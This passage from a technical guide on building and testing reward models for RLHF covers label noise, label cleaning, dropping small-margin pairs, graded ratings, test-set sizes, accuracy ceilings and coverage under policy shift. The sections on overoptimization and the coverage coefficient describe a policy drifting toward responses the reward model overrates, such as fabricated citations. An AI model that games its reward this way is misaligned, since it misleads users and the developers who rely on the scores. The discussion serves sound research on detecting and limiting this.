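If 30% of the labels are flipped, a response that would have been preferred 95% of the time is preferred only 68% of the time. Most labels still favor the better response, so accuracy can hold up, but the margin that the model learns falls from 2.9 to 0.75. In policy training with β at 0.5, the true margin would multiply the odds of the better response by 361, and the learned margin would multiply them by only 4.5. A developer who measures only accuracy could miss the smaller margin.

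If the developer knows the flip rate, the loss can allow for it:

loss = −ln[(1 − e) σ(m) + e σ(−m)]

With enough labels, a reward model trained on this loss recovers the margin of 2.9. The loss also limits the effect of each mistaken label. At a predicted margin of 3, a label that contradicts the model normally produces a gradient of size 0.95 with respect to the margin, but with e at 0.3 the size falls to 0.06. The loss weakens correct labels that contradict the model by the same amount. If the model wrongly favours a long answer with a fabricated citation by a margin of 3, a correct label against that answer also produces a gradient of only 0.06.

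### Errors that all point the same way

Random label flips shrink margins, but errors that annotators share can reverse them. In the earlier example, annotators correctly judged only 30% of the pairs in which the worse answer sounded more confident. Label smoothing with t = 0.8 would raise the average target for the better answer in those pairs from 0.30 to 0.38, so the reward model would still learn to prefer the worse answer, but by a smaller margin.

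Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves each altered rating one step up or down at random. A slight preference could become a tie or a stronger preference, but never its opposite. This noise did little harm. The RewardBench average was 0.846 even when every rating was altered, and the lowest average at any noise level was 0.808. This is good evidence that reward models tolerate annotators who are imprecise about how strong their preferences are, but the test didn't include biases that annotators share, such as favouring confident answers.

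#### Cleaning labels with a reward model

Flipping labels is worthwhile only if the developer can find a group of them that are wrong more often than right. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for such labels in the Anthropic HH data. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders, then averaged the models' predicted margins in favour of each recorded label. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs.

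To check this measure, they ranked a separate validation set by average margin and had GPT-4 label it. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margin, 54% of the pairs near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest. Flipping the labels in the lowest group would therefore make about 84% of them agree with GPT-4. If GPT-4's labels are treated as correct, each flipped pair would carry 0.45 of the signal of a perfect label by the rough measure used earlier, and a pair near zero less than 0.01.

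Flipping the labels of the lowest-ranked fifth of the training pairs improved reward models trained on those pairs. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained on the full dataset, flipping or softening doubtful labels gave more stable results across validation sets and during policy training. In GPT-4 evaluations, the resulting policies were clearly less harmful but only slightly more helpful.

The ten reward models can share a mistake because they learned from the same labels. In the earlier dataset, 200 of the 10,000 pairs contain a fabricated citation. If all ten models measured only length, they would give a negative margin to every pair in which the shorter response won. These are 3,430 ordinary pairs and 190 pairs in which annotators rightly rejected the fabricated citation. Dropping all 3,620 would leave only pairs in which the longer response won, and flipping their labels would make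 the longer response the winner in all 10,000. Either way, the cleaning would remove all the evidence against both length and fabricated citations, and a new reward model would agree with the cleaned labels perfectly.

This is an extreme case, since real reward models learn more than length, but it shows why a developer should ask annotators who can check the answers to relabel a sample of the flagged pairs before flipping any labels. If the new annotators agree with the original labels in one recognizable group, such as pairs with cited sources, the developer should keep that group's labels.

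### Using how strongly people preferred a response

Many annotators say how much better one response is, and developers have several ways to use this. Afsharrad and colleagues compare three common ones with their own:

- An added margin, −ln σ(m − k), where k might be 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The reward model has to separate the responses further when the preference is strong.
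- A scaled loss, −k ln σ(m), where k runs from 1 to 3. A strong preference pushes up to three times as hard.
- Soft labels that depend on the rating, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest.
- An ordinal loss, which treats each rating as a range of margins and learns the boundaries between the ranges from the data.

The first three methods rely on different assumptions about the same rating. For a pair rated "significantly better", training with a soft label of 0.95 stops widening the gap between the two responses' rewards once it reaches 2.9. The added margin and the scaled loss always favor a wider gap, though the gradient shrinks as the gap grows.

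The ordinal loss extends the formula for ties. If "slightly better" covers margins from ζ₁ to ζ₂, then:

P(slightly better) = σ(ζ₂ − m) − σ(ζ₁ − m)

With boundaries at 0.69 and 2, the loss on a pair rated "slightly better" is lowest at a margin of 1.35, halfway between them. Training on that rating therefore raises margins below 1.35 and lowers margins above it. The boundaries need a penalty on their size, because without one, a model that already puts every pair in the right range could keep lowering its loss by making all the scores and boundaries larger.

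Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Averaging their six results for each method gives:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Added margin | 0.754 | 0.628 |
| Scaled loss | 0.768 | 0.620 |
| Soft labels set by rating | 0.738 | 0.599 |
| Ordinal loss, same boundaries in both directions | 0.785 | 0.638 |

The ordinal loss did best on average, but with Mistral 7B as the base model, the scaled loss did better on RewardBench with both datasets. The soft labels did poorly, but they came from a fixed conversion of the ratings, not from measured agreement between annotators, so this result isn't evidence against vote fractions.

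They also report that the ordinal loss made mistakes less severe. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors on RewardBench, in which it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average, compared with 282 errors and 0.5 points for the ordinal model. The drop in the number of errors is a real improvement, but the drop in their size is harder to interpret. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by eight would make its errors 87% smaller without changing any rankings, and the penalty on the boundaries may have had a similar effect. A fair comparison would also need each model's margins on the pairs it ranked correctly.

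The ordinal loss learns the boundaries between ratings, so a developer could fit separate boundaries for each annotation company whose annotators use the scale differently. But when annotators disagree and their ratings average to zero, as happens in HelpSteer3, the loss would treat that zero as a judgement that the two responses are about equal.

#### Response time and agreement

Developers can also estimate how strong a preference is without asking annotators. People tend to answer more slowly when a choice is close, but they also take longer over long responses, and some people are slower in general. *ResponseRank* therefore uses only relative differences within groups of similar comparisons. Within a group, a faster answer or closer agreement between annotators counts as a sign of a stronger preference, and training encourages the predicted margins to follow the same order. The experiments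 with language models used agreement between annotators as the signal, while the tests of response time used simulated times. Real response times are easy to record but less well tested for this purpose.

### Whether to drop pairs with small margins

Cleaning could also remove close pairs whose labels aren't clearly wrong, but it's unclear whether those pairs are worth keeping. The evidence comes partly from reward models and partly from DPO, and the two sets of results may not agree.

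#### Tests on reward models

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, make the case for dropping them. They trained a reward model on the Anthropic HH data, ranked the pairs by the size of the predicted margin, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest margins. They then used each reward model to train a policy. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset, and these were the win rates:

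| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best filtered subsets contained 40%, 60% and 50% of the pairs respectively. Lin and colleagues chose these percentages using the same win rates they report, which slightly inflates the subsets' results, but filtering beat random selection at nearly every size they tried. Keeping too few pairs usually made the policies worse, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

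Filtering barely changed the reward models' accuracy. It did raise what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability a model gives to the recorded label. If accuracy stays the same, this number can still rise because the model has become more confident. The win rates are therefore better evidence for filtering than the tests of the reward models.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. A hard label treats a preference of, say, 60% as if it were 100%, and they calculate how far this moves the loss from its correct value. For a single pair, the difference is:

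error in the loss = (1 − p) × margin

Lin and colleagues average the squares of the two factors separately and multiply the averages, which makes a low p look harmful at any margin. But p tends to rise with the margin. When the margin is zero, the error is zero, because the loss is the same whichever response the label favours. If p follows the Bradley–Terry model, the error is largest at a margin of about 1.3, where the better response wins 78% of the time. This error is therefore no reason to drop the closest pairs first.

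In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* by Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), the argument starts from the choices that a reward model has to make later. They measure regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the response that the model scores highest. Their bound has the form:

regret ≤ constant × (squared error in the scores)^(1/(3 − 2α))

Here α is close to 1 if the best response usually wins by a clear margin, and 0 if nothing is known about the margins. Leaving out the constant, a squared error of 0.01 gives 0.01 when α is 1 and about 0.22 when α is 0. Clear preferences make learning easier because small errors in the scores rarely change which response ranks first. But α describes the choices the reward model will be used to make, so dropping close pairs from the training data doesn't make those choices clearer.

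Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of ambiguous labels on small neural networks. They generated 16,384 training comparisons from a known reward, then replaced the preference probabilities for 10% to 80% of them with values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose as they altered more labels. They suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous samples, but the experiment didn't compare dropping those samples with keeping them. The altered labels also made clear choices look ambiguous, whereas the label on a naturally ambiguous pair may accurately reflect a small margin.

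Other tests on reward models give mixed support for filtering. Wang, Zheng and colleagues split their training pairs into ten groups by average predicted margin and trained a reward model on each. Groups with margins near zero produced models that did no better than guessing, but the group with the largest margins didn't produce the best model. Its training loss quickly fell towards zero while its validation loss rose, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Softening the labels slowed this overfitting and improved performance considerably.

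A large predicted margin can therefore mean that a pair contains an obvious clue, such as a refusal, and a reward model can rank the pair correctly by learning only that clue. Shen and colleagues looked at similarity directly by comparing a training set of clearly different responses with a random set of the same size. Accuracy differed little for models with at least 1 billion parameters, but the clearly different pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model.

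#### Tests on DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured how hard each pair was by training policies with DPO on half of the dataset and calculating their loss on the other half. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the results. The order of difficulty was similar across different runs. They then compared several treatments on UltraFeedback, using a benchmark on which a language model compares each policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. These are the win rates after a correction for length:

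| Treatment | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original labels | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Flip labels that a separate reward model disputes | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Label smoothing | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Drop the hardest half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Gao and colleagues argue that most of the hard pairs aren't mislabeled, since flipping their labels helped so little. They also flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of another dataset, which didn't help. That second test is weaker evidence than it looks, because if half the labels in a group are wrong, flipping them all still leaves half wrong.

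Their explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. Qwen 2.5 models did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data at 3 billion parameters and the easiest 81% at 14 billion. A developer who filters data for a small model should therefore save the removed pairs for a larger one. But even the largest model did best without the hardest fifth, so the experiment doesn't show that size alone solves the problem.

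A later comparison casts some doubt on the size of the benefit. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same filtering method on UltraFeedback with a newer language model as the judge. For Llama 3 8B, filtering raised the ordinary win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-corrected win rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Longer answers may therefore account for much of the gain, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses.

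Pang and colleagues argue that small-margin pairs are useful with a different loss. They define difficulty by the gap between two ratings from a language model. They train on the easier pairs with DPO, then on the 7,387 hardest with ordinary supervised training:

loss = −average log-probability of each token in the preferred response

For Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-corrected win rate to 14.4% and the uncorrected rate to 36.7%. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the same policy scored 16.6%, below plain DPO's 20.4%. Treating more pairs this way also worsened the results, and with 30,653 pairs the length-corrected rate fell to 3.8%.

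This is evidence that the preferred responses are worth imitating, but not that a model can learn anything useful from the comparisons, because the loss doesn't use the rejected response. A reward model doesn't generate text, so it can't be trained with this loss.

One reason close pairs can harm DPO doesn't apply to reward models. DPO only has to increase the gap between two log-probabilities, so it can succeed by lowering both, as long as it lowers the rejected response's more. When two responses share most of their wording, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's. In a reward model, lowering both scores by the same amount changes nothing.

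The 2024 study of active selection described earlier also favoured small margins for DPO, but it used consistent labels from a reward model rather than labels from people.

For reward models, the evidence supports dropping pairs of near-identical responses, but not every pair with a small predicted margin. If each response is better in a different way, soft labels are a better choice than dropping the pair, provided the developer has enough votes to set them.

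### What filtering does to coverage

A predicted margin can be small because people disagree about which response is better, or because the reward model hasn't learned to tell the responses apart. The second cause is more likely in subjects with few training pairs, so a filter that drops small-margin pairs may remove the most pairs from the subjects that already have the fewest.

Suppose a dataset has 9,000 pairs about everyday questions and 1,000 about law, and the developer drops the 4,000 with the smallest predicted margins. If the reward model is so unsure about law that 80% of the legal pairs are among them, the filter removes 800 legal pairs and 3,200 everyday pairs. Only 200 legal pairs remain, and their share falls from 10% to 3.3%. At $1.30 each, the discarded legal labels cost $1,040, and the remaining ones probably cover the easiest legal questions. Overall accuracy may still rise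 on a test set made up mostly of everyday questions.

Filtering within each subject limits the damage. Lin and colleagues kept the original ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs when they filtered, so that the data wouldn't become biased towards one of them. Dropping the lowest 40% within each subject would leave 600 legal pairs instead of 200. This preserves the proportions, but it will still remove the hardest legal pairs, even if they are the only ones that test whether a cited case exists.

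Filtering can also reduce connectivity. Luo and colleagues assume that the comparisons link all the possible responses well enough, and their bound on the squared error grows in inverse proportion to a measure of this. Take three kinds of answer to a risky question: a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer. The dataset compares refusals with partial answers and partial answers with full ones, but never refusals with full ones. If the two kinds of comparison make up shares u and v of the total, the measure is:

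connectivity = 1 − √(1 − 3uv)

With 5,000 comparisons of each kind, connectivity is 0.5. Suppose annotators often disagree when comparing partial and full answers, and a filter removes all but 250 of those comparisons. Connectivity falls to 0.07, which makes this part of the bound on the error about seven times as large, before counting the effect of having fewer pairs. If the filter removes all 5,000, connectivity is zero, and the data don't determine how a full answer should score against the other two.

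Some of those comparisons should therefore stay in the dataset even if their labels are doubtful. The developer can use the fraction of votes each response received as a soft label, or pay for a few more votes on each pair.

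## Testing the extended reward model and deciding where to collect next

After extending a dataset, a developer usually checks the new reward model's average accuracy on a held-out test set. This average can hide a serious failure on a small group of pairs. If accuracy on a group that makes up 2% of the test set falls from 90% to 40%, the average falls by one point, and a gain of about one point on the remaining pairs would offset that.

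### How many test pairs each group needs

A test set of 1,000 pairs contains only 20 from that group. With n pairs and an accuracy of a, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

With 20 pairs and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is 22 points either way. Estimating accuracy within five points takes about 385 pairs, and a random test set would need about 19,000 pairs to include that many from a group this small. Sampling the same number of pairs from each group is cheaper, as long as the average weights the groups by their real shares. For ten groups, that means 3,850 pairs, or about $15,000 with three votes per pair at $1.30 per vote. The figure of 385 is for the worst case, and 139 pairs per group are enough if accuracy is 90%.

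Published comparisons of reward models often use small test sets. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models against human preferences on 120 to 376 pairs per subject. On 195 coding pairs, a proprietary model scored 73.9% and a public one 57.3%, a gap too wide to be chance. On 200 miscellaneous pairs, the scores were 71.5% and 65.5%, a gap that could easily be chance.

Testing the old and new reward models on the same pairs compares them more precisely, because only the pairs on which they differ affect the result. If the new model corrects 30 of the old one's mistakes on 385 pairs and makes 15 new ones, it gains 3.9 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard error of 1.7. The standard error would be about 3 if each model had its own test set.

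Results by group can also suggest what the dataset lacks. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found that no reward model ranked high on every dimension of preference it tested. It suggests that the training data may have concentrated on some dimensions and neglected others, although the training methods may also have contributed.

### The ceiling set by noisy labels

If each test pair has one label, even a reward model that always picks the response most people prefer can expect a score no higher than the average share of people on the majority side. A developer can bound this ceiling from a, the share of pairs on which two annotators agree:

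a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If annotators agree on 68% of pairs, the ceiling on a reward model's test accuracy is between 68% and 80%. It is 68% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 80% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. A reward model that scores 75% may therefore have little room to improve.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, put the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1% on a task where tastes differ. Panels of five professional designers compared images from four image generators on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. A small network trained on the designers' choices scored 61.1%, a little under half the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

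Ceilings calculated from a few votes can be too high. If five annotators chose at random, the majority side would still get 69% of the votes on average, so it is safer to start from the agreement between pairs of annotators. Several public datasets have enough votes for this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, among others, because they have several annotations per comparison.

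When a model scores below the ceiling, a developer can check whether the labels are wrong by relabelling the pairs that good models most often miss. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports relabelling 50 such pairs from RewardBench. The majority label from three new annotators matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time, so nearly all the errors came from the models rather than the labels.

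### What a test of clear cases misses

Keeping only pairs with a clear winner raises the ceiling, but it also removes the comparisons that matter most when a policy's responses are all fairly good. Suppose labels are right on 95% of clear pairs and 70% of close ones, and two reward models have these accuracies:

| Reward model | True accuracy, clear pairs | True accuracy, close pairs | Measured, clear pairs | Measured, close pairs |
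|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 50% | 93% | 50% |
| Y | 96% | 80% | 91% | 62% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 95% | 70% |

A test of clear pairs would favour X, even though X only guesses on close ones. Y's score of 62% is better than it looks, because the ceiling is 70%. Developers should therefore report accuracy on clear and close pairs separately. Where people are divided, accuracy means little, and it is more useful to compare the predicted probability with the share of votes.

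*Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) found a similar problem in robotics. The three reward models it tested ordered 72% to 77% of outcomes correctly on simple tasks such as picking up and placing objects. But one of them was poorly calibrated on failures of safety and quality, which were rare in its pretraining data.

Offering more than two responses also makes the test harder. *RMGAP* (2026) counts a success only if the preferred response scores above all the alternatives. It also checks whether the ranking stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased, which could expose a model that relies on wording.

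### Transfer between preference datasets

A held-out test set usually comes from the same source as the training pairs, so it can't show how a reward model handles other prompts and other annotators. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested this with three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model on half of the recorded labels, used it to label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the small model's labels, a method called weak-to-strong training. They then tested both models on that dataset and on the other two in its category.

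For models from the Llama family, these were some of the large model's gains over the small one, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Gain on its own test set | Gain on the other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.1 | PKU-SafeRLHF 2.0, RAIL 0.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 | HelpSteer3 5.8, Anthropic Helpful 0.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | UltraFeedback 4.8, Anthropic Helpful 1.5 |

A gain on the home test set was a poor predictor of gains on other test sets. The zero gain on RAIL is less notable because training on the recorded Anthropic Harmless labels instead would have added only 1.8 points there.

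Le and colleagues also trained the large model on recorded labels, which shows what a change of dataset costs when the labels are as good as the dataset offers:

| Tested on | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Trained on Anthropic Helpful | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 61.0% | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.5% | 71.5% | 77.3% |

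Across all six datasets and two model families, a model trained on a different dataset's recorded labels scored 5.2 points lower on average than one trained on the target's own. Replacing the recorded labels with AI labels lowered the score by only another 1.2 points. Calculated from the accuracies, the drop from changing datasets was 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness, partly because models trained on other datasets did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than the model trained on it.

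In this experiment, the choice of dataset mattered much more than the quality of the labels. But the result doesn't show that new prompts would close the gap, because, as Le and colleagues point out, their datasets also differ in response styles, annotation methods and preferences. The preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. If the two sets of annotators wanted different things, adding Anthropic Helpful pairs to HelpSteer3 would widen coverage but also change what the model learns to prefer. A developer can check for this by having their own annotators relabel a few hundred pairs from the other dataset under the developer's guideline. If the new labels often contradict the original ones, the two datasets reflect different preferences.

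AI labels are also riskier on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used weak image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs to label corrupted ones, then trained a stronger model on those labels. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the stronger model did worse than the weak model that supplied its labels.

### How policy training moves the responses

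In overoptimization, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people see stalls or falls. This can happen as training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates and that are rare in the labelled pairs.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this problem can remain even with unlimited labels on the original responses. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training makes it most accurate on the responses that appear most often in its training data. The model that best fits the old policy's responses may therefore be a poor fit for the new policy's.

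Ackermann and colleagues propose retraining the reward model at intervals on the same pairs, weighting each pair by how much more likely the current policy is than the old one to write both responses. These weights are the same kind of ratios that Xia and colleagues use, and they can become just as extreme. Raising them to a power below 1 makes them less extreme but adds some bias. For example, a power of 0.5 reduces a weight of 54 to about 7. Ackermann and colleagues report better policies on summarization and chatbot tasks without any new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports better results from adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during training. However, reweighting can't help with kinds of responses missing from the old pairs.

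The shift doesn't always make a reward unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a language-model judge's reward with an answer key on 25,600 answers sampled from a small policy during training. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy hadn't learned to produce answers that the judge overrated. The run was short and used questions with known answers, so it is weak evidence about essays or advice.

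A fixed benchmark can't detect this shift. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that policy training uses the reward model only on the training prompts and the current policy's responses, and that accuracy on other pairs may be misleading. Without an answer key, collecting three votes on each of 385 fresh pairs costs about $1,500 per check.

### The coverage coefficient

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, measure how far the policy has moved from the labelled data with a coverage coefficient:

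C = √(1 + χ²), where 1 + χ² = the sum of (share under the policy)² / (share in the labelled data)

The sum runs over every combination of prompt and response. C is 1 if the two distributions match, and it grows quickly if the policy often writes something that is rare in the labelled data. For rewards between 0 and 1, Tang and colleagues prove that:

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × √(mean squared error of the reward model on the labelled distribution)

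Suppose every response is either ordinary or contains a fabricated citation, and 2% of the labelled responses are of the second kind. The reward model scores ordinary responses exactly right but scores those with a fabricated citation 0.71 too high. Its mean squared error on the labelled distribution is 0.02 × 0.71², or about 0.01, so its root mean squared error is about 0.1.

| Policy's responses with a fabricated citation | C | Actual overestimate of average reward | Bound |
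|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but the error grows because the policy has moved towards the responses that it overrates.

The coefficient is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. If legal questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the prompts the policy receives, the prompt factor is 1.4. Adding new prompts reduces the prompt factor, while adding new responses to existing prompts reduces the response factor.

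A labelling budget can lower the bound in two ways. Better or more labels can reduce the reward model's error on the labelled distribution, and collecting pairs closer to what the policy writes can reduce C. Because the two terms multiply, halving either one halves the bound. Tang and colleagues say their analysis gives no rule for how many preference labels to buy, but they do give one for sampling responses to evaluate a policy. If every response costs the same, the bound favours one response to each of many prompts over several responses to fewer prompts.

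The bound is also hard to calculate. It requires the reward model's error against the true reward, which can't be measured from pairwise labels, and with real text the ratios between the two distributions can be very large. The bound is more useful as a reason to compare the policy's responses with the labelled ones than as a number to compute.

### Collecting pairs from the current policy

The most direct way to reduce C is to label responses that the current policy writes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for online DPO, which collects new pairs from the policy each round. If each batch is large enough, the policy moves closer to the ideal one, so its next responses give more information about what the ideal policy would write.

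Their coverage number, also written C, measures something different. It is the largest factor by which the ideal policy's responses may vary more than the sampled ones in some direction of feature space. To bring the policy's weights within ε of the ideal ones, the labels needed are roughly:

fixed data from the starting policy: C/ε²

fresh data each round: the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε)

Here R limits how far the ideal weights can be from the starting ones. With C at 1,000, R at 4 and ε at 0.1, fixed data needs about 100,000 labels and fresh data about 3,700, leaving out constants and smaller factors. Fresh collection still needs at least about C labels in each batch, including the first.

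The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the policy adjusts a weighted sum of known features, and that some choice of weights gives the ideal policy. It also assumes that the labeller has the preferences the policy is meant to learn. If the labeller is biased, the policy converges to the biased preferences.

In the experiments, reward models supplied the labels. On a general chat task, three rounds of fresh data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%. On summaries, training on fixed data soon stopped helping, while fresh data kept improving the policy. But the fixed summary data came from only the first of five rounds, so the policy trained on fresh data learned from five times as many labels. These results show that fresh pairs are useful, but not that they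 improve a policy more than fixed pairs do on the same labeling budget.

Collecting only from the current policy would also be risky. If nearly every response now contains a fabricated citation, both responses in a pair will usually have one, so the labels won't show how fabricated citations affect preferences. Kim and colleagues analyse a mixture that doesn't depend on the policy's coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the second half comes from a fixed selection that spreads the pairs over the feature space, much like the D-optimal design described earlier. For a reward model, the second half could come from older policies and different models, which would also improve connectivity by linking the new responses to the old ones. Even then, fresh pairs may not correct a mistake, as Tien and colleagues found with their simulated robots.

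### Choosing what to buy next

The test results by group show where the reward model fails, but not why. A small relabelling exercise can help:

1. Measure accuracy for each group on held-out pairs and on fresh pairs from the current policy.
2. In each group that scores well below its ceiling, draw 100 pairs at random.
3. Have three careful annotators label each pair separately, with time to check facts and the option to answer "cannot decide".
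4. Compare their majority answers with the original labels and with the reward model's choices.

At $1.30 a label, this costs $390 per group, or more with experts. The sample should be random because the reward model's apparent mistakes contain a much higher share of bad labels than the dataset as a whole. If the model and the labels are each right 90% of the time and err independently, half of the model's apparent mistakes are labeling errors.

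Four invented groups show how to read the results:

| Group | Careful annotators agree with each other | Original labels match them | Reward model matches them | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal citations | 95% | 93% | 62% | More coverage |
| Medical advice | 94% | 70% | 66% | More precise labels |
| Condolence messages | 60% | 61% | 58% | Nothing until the guideline is clearer |
| Everyday questions | 95% | 93% | 92% | Nothing |

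In the legal group, the labels are good but the reward model hasn't learned from them. If it ranks old responses to legal prompts accurately but not the current policy's responses, the developer should collect fresh responses. If it ranks both poorly, the dataset probably needs more legal prompts. If the dataset already has thousands of legal pairs, the model may have learned a shortcut. A map of the training pairs can help find the shortcut, and matched pairs can help correct it.

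In the medical group, extra votes will help if the errors look random. If the errors mostly favour the more confident answer, the developer needs annotators who can check the medical claims, and should have them relabel existing pairs before buying new pairs.

For condolence messages, even careful annotators disagree, so neither new pairs nor more votes will settle which message is better. The developer should ask the annotators how they chose. Perhaps one preferred warmth and another practical advice because the guideline mentions only "helpfulness". The developer can then add to the guideline which matters more and have the same 100 pairs relabelled. If agreement rises from 60% to 85%, the old guideline was a large part of the problem, and the old labels in this group are doubtful. High agreement doesn't prove that the new guideline is right, because a rule to prefer the shorter message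 would also produce it.

If agreement stays low, annotators may have different tastes or no real preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences to responses with no underlying preference. Having the same people repeat some of their judgments can help distinguish these cases. It is worth recording stable differences between annotators as soft labels, but not paying for answers that change at random.

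The next round also needs new test pairs. Suppose a reward model is 80% accurate on each of 20 groups, and the developer tests it on 100 pairs from each group. By chance alone, the lowest score will be about 73%. If the developer buys more labels for that group and tests the model again on new pairs, the group's score will probably rise by about seven points even if the labels didn't improve the model. The developer can measure the labels' effect fairly by scoring the old and new reward models on the same new pairs.
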